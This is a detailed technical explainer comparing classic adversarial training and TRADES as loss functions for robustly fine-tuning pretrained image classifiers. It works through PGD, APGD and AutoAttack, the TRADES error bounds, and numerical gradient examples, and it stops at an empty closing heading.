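# Classic adversarial training and TRADES as losses for robust fine-tuning

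## Adversarial examples and robust fine-tuning

Robust fine-tuning trains an image classifier by adapting a neural network, already trained on a large collection of images, to a new and usually smaller task. At the same time, it trains the network to resist small input changes that an attacker chooses to cause mistakes. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the output of a loss function, which is higher for worse predictions. Two loss functions dominate robust fine-tuning. Classic adversarial training (Classic AT) measures the error on attacked images. TRADES measures the error on untouched images and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's output. Both require running an attack during training.

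### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an ordinary-looking input with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) coined the term. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his co-authors then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The panda looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

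Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference between adversarial and random changes with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has $n$ inputs, the weights have average magnitude $m$, and the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. If the attacker changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the output moves by 7, a large shift even though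 each change is invisible. Random changes match the signs of their weights only about half the time, so their effects mostly cancel. This argument is exact for a linear model and applies to a deep network only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly persuasive because an attack that treats the network as linear fools it so reliably.

### The limit ε and how to measure it

The exercise is pointless without a limit on the attacker's changes, because the attacker could paint a gibbon over the panda. The limit can also be too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each of them by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Researchers therefore fix a small number, ε, and allow only attacked images $x'$ whose distance from the clean image $x$ is at most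 ε.

The distance is usually one of three norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squares of the changes), and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Under $\ell_\infty$, a limit of 4/255 means each value may move by up to four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and all of them may move at once. Some papers leave out the division and write ε = 8 for 8/255.

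A model that resists attacks bounded in one norm is not automatically protected against attacks bounded in another. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet et al., 2025), a large benchmark of robust fine-tuning, tests models at limits of 4/255 under $\ell_\infty$, 2 under $\ell_2$ and 75 under $\ell_1$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 values. Changing each value by 4/255 produces an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.1 and an $\ell_1$ distance of about 2,360, both far over the benchmark's limits. Conversely, an attacker with an $\ell_1$ limit of 75 can switch 75 values from black to full brightness, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

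All these limits approximate what a person would notice. Mądry and colleagues make this point and call for better measures of perceptual similarity.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within ε. The two can differ greatly. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under a simple attack with a large ε of 0.3.

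Training against attacks closes part of that gap but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the same paper's wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Training against attacks at ε = 8/255 gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. This trade-off comes up in every comparison of Classic AT with TRADES, and reporting only one of the two accuracies can hide it.

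Robust accuracy is also harder to measure than clean accuracy, because nobody can try every change within ε. Testers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step attack, 50.0% under a 7-step version of that attack, and 56.1% under a one-step attack.

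*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to reduce this problem. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Three of them use the network's gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and gets 5,000 tries. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack still gives an upper bound on true robustness, but a much tighter one than most earlier papers had offered.

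### Training against an attack

Adversarial training consists of two nested problems. The inner problem, or inner maximisation, is an attack that holds the network's weights fixed and searches within ε for the change to the image that most raises a chosen loss. The outer problem is ordinary training, which holds the attacked image fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. The procedure alternates between the two, repeating the attack for each batch because a change that fooled the network before an update may no longer fool it afterwards.

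Mądry and colleagues gave this scheme its standard form. They justify the outer step with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. It implies that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, taken at the worst-case input, gives a direction that also lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledge that real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions of a smooth loss and an exact solution to the inner problem, and they rely on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

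Robustness depends a good deal on how well the attack solves the inner problem. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow range of changes this attack produces and showed no resistance to stronger attacks. This is why adversarial training uses an attack with several steps.

### One step of PGD

The usual multi-step attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name is a little unfortunate, since here it climbs). Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the possible labels of image $x$, and $y$ for the true label. The loss it climbs is typically the cross-entropy, CE, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to $y$: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. One step of PGD is then

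$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x'_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'_k),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far every value moves in its direction. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any value more than ε from its clean value back within that limit.

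Suppose a pixel value is 100 out of 255, ε is 4/255 and α is 1/255. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 101, 102, 103 and 104. A fifth step would take it to 105, but the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value moves back down. Discarding the gradient's size suits the $\ell_\infty$ limit, which lets each pixel value move by up to ε regardless of how many others move.

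With a single step of size ε, PGD becomes the fast gradient sign method, the attack used in the panda picture. Its inventors designed it for speed, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that it does not try to find the best possible change. Several small steps work better because the network is only approximately linear, and each new gradient corrects the direction. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point near the clean image, whereas Heuillet and colleagues describe it as starting from the clean image itself.

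PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. In its favour, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. But it can fail badly. When a network is almost certain of the right label, the gradient of the cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published model where this happened for nearly every pixel value. Dividing the model's raw output scores by a constant made the attack much more effective, even though this changes none of the model's decisions. For this reason, one of AutoAttack's components maximizes a different loss.

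### What APGD changes

PGD's other weakness is its fixed step size. Large steps overshoot, small steps may never get far enough, and the best value differs from model to model. Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced along with AutoAttack, adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it resumes from the best point it has found. It also uses momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous one.

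The user only has to choose the number of steps. With ten steps, Croce and Hein's formula puts the first checkpoint at step 3, so even a short run has time to adapt. They compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, and with the cross-entropy loss it beat the best of the six on 32 of the models. The margin was modest, with robust accuracy averaging 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the strongest PGD version. For someone training many networks, the larger benefit is probably not having to tune a step size for each one.

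### Why ten steps cost about ten times as much

An ordinary training update needs one forward pass through the network, from image to prediction, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each step of PGD or APGD also needs one of each, so ten attack steps followed by the weight update take eleven pairs of passes instead of one. Heuillet and colleagues, who use APGD with ten steps and ε = 4/255, put the computation at ten times that of ordinary fine-tuning. At that rate, going through a dataset five times with attacks takes about as much computation as going through it fifty times without them.

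### Backbones, heads and fine-tuning protocols

A fine-tuned classifier has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is the pretrained network, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head is a new output layer, typically a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. The head starts from random weights because the new task has its own labels. For example, a network pretrained on everyday objects has no output for "Boeing 737".

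Full fine-tuning updates all the weights in the backbone and the head, while linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the head. Heuillet and colleagues use three setups: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. In full fine-tuning, they give the backbone and the head separate learning rates (which set the size of the weight updates), whereas several earlier studies used one rate for the whole model.

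Linear probing saves less computation in robust training than in standard training. Because the backbone is frozen, standard training can compute each image's features once and reuse them. An attack changes the pixels each time, so robust training needs passes through the whole network at every step.

Backbones also differ in whether they were pretrained on adversarial examples. Robust pretraining includes them, so the backbone already has some resistance to attack before fine-tuning. A non-robust backbone is pretrained only on clean images, so fine-tuning has to supply all of the resistance. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) reports that nearly all widely used public models are non-robust. One reason is that attack steps multiply the compute needed for training, and pretraining sets are very large. Another is that the people who build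 these models mostly want broadly useful features and leave robustness to whoever adapts them.

Starting from a pretrained backbone is most useful when labelled images are scarce, as they often are in medical imaging and aerospace. A model with random initial weights can rarely learn good visual features from a few thousand images, whereas a pretrained backbone already has them. The benefits Ngnawé and colleagues list include faster convergence, better performance on new images and less computation. Faster convergence matters more when every update takes ten times the usual computation. On Caltech, a dataset of varied objects, they fine-tuned a non-robust Swin transformer with Classic AT at ε = 4/255 and reached 80.0% clean accuracy and 57.2% robust accuracy. Other combinations of backbone and dataset gave far worse results.

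The literature gives little guidance on which loss to use when fine-tuning a pretrained backbone on a small dataset. Heuillet and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that Classic AT and TRADES are both popular for robust fine-tuning, but that published studies choose between them inconsistently and there is no consensus on which to use. They cite an earlier comparison that found TRADES more effective, but it tested models trained from random weights.

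## How the two losses work

On an attacked image, Classic AT trains the network to predict the true label, while TRADES trains it to match its own prediction on the clean image.

### The two formulas

Write $p = f_\theta(x)$ for the probabilities that the network gives on the clean image, $p' = f_\theta(x')$ for those on the attacked image, and $p_y$ and $p'_y$ for the probability of the true label in each. Classic AT, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, is

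$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}(p',y)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{CE}(p',y)=-\ln p'_y$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels, in practice over the training set. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the weight update.

TRADES comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its usual form is

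$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{p'_j}$$

The clean term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The KL divergence measures how far the attacked prediction has moved from the clean one. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how much this divergence counts, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. The attack here maximizes the divergence rather than the cross-entropy, so it doesn't use the label.

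The notation for β varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, while Song, He and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training*, write it as λ, so a λ of 6 in one paper can match a λ of 1/6 in another. A common value is β = 6, which Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and which *SORA* (2026) adopts on their recommendation.

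The original paper also leaves the form of the divergence term open, requiring only some loss between the two predictions and giving cross-entropy as its example. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) uses cross-entropy, whereas Song and colleagues and *SORA* use the KL divergence. The cross-entropy between two predictions equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. The attack cannot change the clean prediction, so both versions lead to the same attack. The weight update differs because the cross-entropy version also pushes clean predictions towards certainty.

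### Robust error as a sum of two errors

Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES for two-class problems. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1, and the classifier computes a single score $g(X)$ and predicts its sign. The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus the clean accuracy, and the robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is one minus the robust accuracy. Both are probabilities over the whole data distribution.

An input can fail under attack for two reasons. Either the classifier gets it wrong already, or the classifier gets it right but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the score is zero. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of the latter the boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$. No input can fall under both descriptions, so

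$$R_{\text{rob}}(g)=R_{\text{nat}}(g)+R_{\text{bdy}}(g)$$

The same split works for any number of classes. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack are on images it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

Lowering one of the errors can raise the other, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example. The inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε. The labels alternate from stripe to stripe, starting with −1. The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the most probable label, makes no natural errors. But every input is within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so an attacker can always change the prediction. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the inputs,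 but no attack can raise its error.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 in this example. The example proves that the trade-off can be unavoidable, but the proof relies on letting the attacker move an input to a point where a different label is correct. With ε = 0.1, the attacker may move the input 0.05, which belongs to class −1, to 0.12, which belongs to class +1. Changing each pixel value by 4/255 doesn't ordinarily turn a photograph of one object into a photograph of another. The example therefore doesn't prove that robust image classifiers must lose clean accuracy, though in experiments they usually do.

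### From the two errors to a loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly, because each one counts mistakes, and the count stays constant until a prediction flips. The standard remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss φ, which is a smoother function of the product $g(X)Y$. This product is positive when the prediction is right. Examples are the hinge loss, $\max(1-g(X)Y,\,0)$, and the logistic loss, $\log_2(1+e^{-g(X)Y})$, which is the two-class cross-entropy in bits instead of nats.

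Zhang and colleagues require φ to be classification-calibrated, which means that wherever one label is more probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher average loss than the best score. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in 2006 that for such losses, a nearly minimal surrogate loss implies a nearly minimal natural error. A function ψ, which depends on the loss, relates how far each of the two is from its minimum.

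Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper combines this result with the split of the robust error. Let $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ be the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach, $R_\phi(g)$ the average surrogate loss of $g$ on clean inputs, and $R^*_\phi$ the lowest possible value of that average. With β in place of 1/λ, the theorem states that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(g)-R^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(g)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(\beta\,g(X)\,g(X')\big)$$

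The robust error exceeds the best possible natural error by at most the sum of an accuracy term and a stability term. The accuracy term depends only on clean inputs and their labels. The stability term is small when the score keeps its sign, by a large margin, everywhere within ε of the input.

The proof starts by subtracting $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ from the robust error, which leaves the excess natural error plus the boundary error. The 2006 result bounds the excess natural error. For the boundary error, the proof drops the condition that the clean prediction is right, which can only increase the probability. This leaves the probability that some allowed $X'$ has a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product $g(X)g(X')$ negative. All the losses that Zhang and colleagues list are at least 1 for a negative product, so the average of φ is at least that probability. Multiplying the product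 by a positive β doesn't change its sign, so the bound holds for every positive β and doesn't single out a value.

The strength of the accuracy part's guarantee depends on ψ. For the hinge loss, ψ returns its input unchanged, so if the average loss is 0.02 above its minimum, the natural error is at most two percentage points above its minimum. For the logistic loss, the same 0.02 guarantees only that the natural error is within about 17 percentage points of its minimum.

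The left-hand side compares the robust error with the best natural error, not with the best robust error. In the striped example the best natural error is 0 and the best robust error is 1/2, so the left-hand side is at least 1/2 for every classifier. Computing the right-hand side there would not distinguish a classifier with the best possible robustness from a mediocre one.

### How tight the bound is

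Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. They show in Theorem 3.2 that for any gap between 0 and 1, there is a data distribution, a classifier and a β for which the left-hand side equals that gap and the right-hand side is almost equal to it. Therefore, no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions and classifiers.

The proof uses a constructed example in which all the data sit on two points and the classifier gives every input a negative score. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and an attack never changes its answer. A large enough β makes the stability part almost vanish, and the whole gap consists of natural error. The theorem thus shows that the older bound on natural error can't be improved in the worst case. It gives little information about how closely the stability part tracks the boundary error of a network that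 an attacker can fool.

Zhang and colleagues also computed both sides of the bound on test images, using a small network trained with the hinge loss and ε = 0.1 to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3. The sides differed by about 0.006 to 0.007. They describe this gap as very small, but the robust error was also only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error. That is reasonable for a bound of this kind, though the test was about as easy as possible because a network can separate these two digits almost perfectly.

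Between this theorem and the loss that people use there are several further steps:

- The usual loss omits $\psi^{-1}$. Zhang and colleagues leave it out for ease of implementation and rely on the weight to make up for it approximately.
- They replace φ with a loss for many classes, such as cross-entropy, and call this extension a heuristic.
- β moves from inside φ, where it multiplies the scores, to the outside, where it multiplies the whole divergence term.
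- The bound contains the exact worst case within ε, whereas training uses whatever a few attack steps find.

The stripes show that these steps can matter. Zhang and colleagues note that their two-class loss leads to the Bayes classifier as β goes to zero and to the constant classifier as β grows without limit. The KL version behaves differently. A classifier that gives 52% to the correct label in every stripe has a clean term of −ln 0.52 = 0.654. An attack turns (0.52, 0.48) into (0.48, 0.52), which is a KL divergence of only 0.0032, so at β = 6 the total loss is 0.673. The best constant classifier gives 50% everywhere and has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. The striped classifier therefore has the lower loss, even though an attacker can fool it on every input. Raising β doesn't prevent this, because for any finite β some probability closer to 50% for the correct label still gives a loss below 0.693.

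The stripes example means that the theorem isn't enough to decide which loss to use on a deep network with a hundred classes. Stripes are unlike the data used to train image classifiers, so the example doesn't count against TRADES as a practical method. The pseudocode in the TRADES paper allows either random or pretrained initial weights, and the theory doesn't depend on that choice.

### Classic AT bounds the robust error directly

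Classic AT's loss bounds the robust error without such a decomposition. In the two-class setting, the loss is the average over examples of the largest $\phi(g(X')Y)$ for any $X'$ within ε of $X$. This largest value is at least 1 whenever an attack succeeds, so the average is at least as large as the robust error.

The argument also holds for many classes, without a heuristic step. If the network ranks some other class above the true label, the true label has a probability of at most one half, and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The robust error is therefore at most the Classic AT loss divided by ln 2. If the average loss is 0.1, at most about 14% of the images averaged can be attacked successfully. Mądry and colleagues had this guarantee in mind when they proposed the formula. It assumes that the attack finds the true maximum. A very small TRADES loss gives similar protection,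 since the clean prediction must then be close to the label and the attacked prediction close to the clean one.

Zhang and colleagues object that the Classic AT bound may be loose on complex problems and that it doesn't capture the trade-off. The complaint about looseness applies to their own bound as well. The one about the trade-off is fairer, and a small calculation shows why. When ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear around the image, the best attack under the $\ell_\infty$ limit gives

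$$\mathrm{CE}(p',y)\ \approx\ \mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}(p,y)\big\|_1$$

Like TRADES, Classic AT contains a clean loss and a penalty for sensitivity to the input, but ε fixes the weight of the penalty. TRADES lets the user set that weight separately. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) makes a similar argument with Taylor expansions. It finds that both losses have a part that orients the decision boundary and a part that smooths the surface around it, and that the smoothing is stronger in TRADES.

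On the stripes, Classic AT ranks the two classifiers correctly. The 52% classifier has a loss of −ln 0.48 = 0.734, above the constant classifier's 0.693. But if the classifier gives only 50.01% to the correct label, its loss falls to 0.6933, barely above the constant classifier's 0.6931, even though an attacker can still fool it everywhere. A classifier can therefore have a nearly minimal Classic AT loss and still have the worst possible robust error.

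*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for two classes. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it always minimizes the error too. The logistic and hinge losses are consistent for natural error, but no convex loss, including these two, is consistent for robust error. Convex losses fail where the two labels are equally likely. The loss is then lowest at a score of zero, and scores just above and just below zero give almost the same loss, but an attacker can move between them and flip the prediction. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) had likewise concluded that many commonly used losses lack such a guarantee. Both results concern worst cases over all data distributions, so it is uncertain how much they matter for photographs with clear labels.

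Later work comes closer to the kind of guarantee TRADES lacks. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) derives a training objective from a non-convex loss. Like TRADES, the objective adds a penalty for change under attack to a clean loss, but the penalty measures how far an attack can shift the score differences between the true class and the others, instead of a KL divergence. Its guarantee applies to many classes, covers neural networks, and compares the robust error with the best robust error in the same family of models. This is encouraging for the general design of TRADES, but the guarantee doesn't transfer to the KL penalty. The paper reports that the new objective clearly beat TRADES on three image datasets. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) still uses TRADES as the state-of-the-art baseline for losses of this type.

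### Two images, worked through

The theory doesn't establish which loss is better, so we compare how they treat individual predictions. Suppose there are three classes and the true label is class 1. On image A, the network correctly predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but an attack changes the prediction to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which is wrong. On image B, the clean prediction of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) is already wrong, and the attack barely changes it, to (0.15, 0.75, 0.1). For simplicity, assume both losses use the same attacked image.

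For image A, Classic AT uses only the 0.4, so its loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.916. The clean term of TRADES is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.3917 − 0.1833 + 0 ≈ 0.208. The TRADES loss is 0.357 + β × 0.208.

For image B, Classic AT gives −ln 0.15 = 1.897, and TRADES gives 1.609 + β × 0.009.

| | Classic AT | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 |
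|---|---|---|---|
| Image A (right but unstable) | 0.916 | 0.565 | 1.608 |
| Image B (wrong but stable) | 1.897 | 1.619 | 1.665 |

Under Classic AT, image B has about twice the loss of image A. At β = 6, TRADES gives the two images almost the same loss. Nearly all of image B's loss comes from the clean term, so raising β barely changes it. Most of image A's loss at β = 6 comes from the divergence. A high β therefore gives more weight in training to images whose predictions change under attack, whether or not the predictions on the clean images were correct.

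### What each loss does to the scores

The difference between the two losses is clearest in their gradients with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the logit and a positive one lowers it.

For the logits of the attacked image, write $y$ also for the list with a 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. The gradients are

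$$\text{Classic AT: } p'-y\qquad\qquad \text{TRADES: } \beta\,(p'-p)$$

The Classic AT formula is the gradient of cross-entropy through a softmax. The TRADES formula follows because the KL divergence, as a function of the attacked scores, equals, up to a constant, a cross-entropy with $p$ in place of the label. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) accordingly describes Classic AT as training with hard labels and TRADES as training with soft labels.

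| | Classic AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | (−0.60, 0.50, 0.10) | β × (−0.30, 0.30, 0) |
| Image B | (−0.85, 0.75, 0.10) | β × (−0.05, 0.05, 0) |

Classic AT pulls the attacked prediction towards the label, and the pull is stronger on image B, where the network's prediction is further from the label. The divergence term in TRADES pulls the attacked prediction towards the network's own clean prediction, which on image B gives 70% to the wrong class. Only the clean term, whose gradient on the clean scores is $p-y$ = (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1), works to correct this mistake. Because the divergence term doesn't use the label, it also works on unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

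The divergence term acts on the clean scores as well, because $p$ appears in it too. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* separates the gradient into a part that holds the clean prediction fixed and a part that holds the attacked prediction fixed. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, derive the clean-side part, which simplifies for class $j$ to

$$\beta\,p_j\Big(\ln\frac{p_j}{p'_j}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\Big)$$

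On image A this is β × (0.246, −0.225, −0.021). The signs are the reverse of those on the attacked scores, so the clean prediction moves towards the attacked one and the two meet somewhere in between. The clean term's gradient, (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), has the opposite signs. For class 1, the sum is −0.3 + 0.246β, which turns positive once β exceeds about 1.2. At β = 6, the combined gradient on the clean image lowers the score of the correct class, even though the network is right and only 70% sure. The gradient on the attacked image still raises that score, and both images share the same weights, so the network won't necessarily forget the class. But this effect could plausibly explain why clean accuracy falls at high β.

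Cui and colleagues show that the clean-side gradient is the gradient of a weighted squared error. This error compares the difference between each pair of scores on the clean image with the same difference on the attacked image, and weights each pair by the product of its two clean probabilities. In their CIFAR-100 runs, replacing the KL loss with this squared error plus a soft-label cross-entropy barely changed the results. Clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 62.5%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 30.3% to 30.2%. Letting the squared error act on the attacked scores too made little difference. Smoothing its weights and averaging them over each class helped more, raising clean accuracy from 62.7% to 65.8% and AutoAttack accuracy from 30.4% to 31.9%.

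### Where the losses coincide

Suppose the network is certain of the right answer on the clean image, so that $p = y$. The clean term in TRADES is then zero and the KL divergence reduces to −ln $p'_y$, which is the Classic AT loss, so the two losses are equal at β = 1. Their gradients on the attacked scores are also equal, since $p'-p$ is now $p'-y$. The clean term has no gradient on the clean scores, and neither does the divergence, because the product of the clean probabilities of any two different classes is zero. Both attacks also maximise the same quantity, since the divergence now equals the cross-entropy.

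A softmax never reaches complete certainty, so the two losses match only approximately. If the clean prediction is (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) and the attacked one is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the loss is 0.511 under Classic AT and 0.470 under TRADES at β = 1. The gradient on the attacked scores is (−0.40, 0.30, 0.10) for Classic AT and (−0.39, 0.295, 0.095) for TRADES.

For any prediction, and with the same attacked image, the difference at β = 1 is

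$$\text{Classic AT}-\text{TRADES}=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\Big(\ln\frac{p_y}{p'_y}-\ln\frac{p_j}{p'_j}\Big)$$

Every term in the difference contains the clean probability of a wrong class, so the difference comes from what the network hasn't yet fitted. With two classes, the TRADES loss is never higher than the Classic AT loss as long as the attack lowers the probability of the true label. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) prove this in another way in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* and conclude that TRADES is easier to optimise. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a lower loss value doesn't by itself make the problem easier. With three classes, the TRADES loss can also be higher. If the label is class 1 and an attack changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), Classic AT gives 0.693 and TRADES gives 1.109, because the attack only moves probability between the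 wrong classes.

With a larger β, the two losses no longer match even on fitted images. At β = 6, an image that the network has fitted perfectly contributes six times its Classic AT loss to the TRADES loss. Image B, which the network gets wrong, contributes slightly less than its Classic AT loss at the same β. Raising β is therefore not equivalent to raising the learning rate, which would scale every image's contribution equally.

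The difference between the two losses therefore depends on β and on how much of the training set the network has fitted. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured the gradients and found that the clean cross-entropy dominates TRADES in the first epochs, when the network has fitted very little. At that stage the network's predictions hardly depend on the image, so an attack can barely change them. A pretrained backbone with an untrained head behaves the same way, so TRADES starts out close to ordinary training, while Classic AT fits attacked images to their labels from the first update.

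## Choices hidden under the name TRADES

A programmer can switch an ordinary training loop to TRADES by replacing the cross-entropy loss with a call to `trades_loss`, which Zhang and colleagues released with their paper. The call sets the attack's step size and number of steps, the norm, ε and β. The function fixes the other choices, including the loss that the attack maximises. Other implementations make some of these choices differently, so two papers can report TRADES results at the same β and ε even though their models were trained differently.

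### The original algorithm

Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure in their Algorithm 1, which repeats four steps until training converges:

1. Read a batch of images and labels.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to its pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.
3. Run K steps of PGD on the copy to raise the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions.
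4. Compute the TRADES loss, average it over the batch, and update the weights.

For CIFAR-10, "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" uses K = 10 attack steps, a step size of 0.007 and ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). A pixel value can reach its limit in five steps, which leaves five more for the attack to change direction.

The noise in step 2 is only about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness step, but the attack depends on it. The divergence has its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a PGD attack that started exactly at the clean image would stay there. The divergence term would then be zero at every update, and the network would receive ordinary training at roughly ten times the usual cost. (In practice, rounding errors might move some pixels, but in arbitrary directions.)

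A little noise is enough because of how the divergence behaves near the clean image. For a small change δ,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,\qquad \nabla_\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\approx F\delta$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information of the prediction with respect to the pixels) describes how strongly each combination of pixel changes moves the prediction. Multiplying the noise by $F$ amplifies the combinations to which the network is most sensitive, so even the first step has a useful direction. The gradient is tiny at that point, but PGD uses only its sign.

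### Which loss the attack maximises

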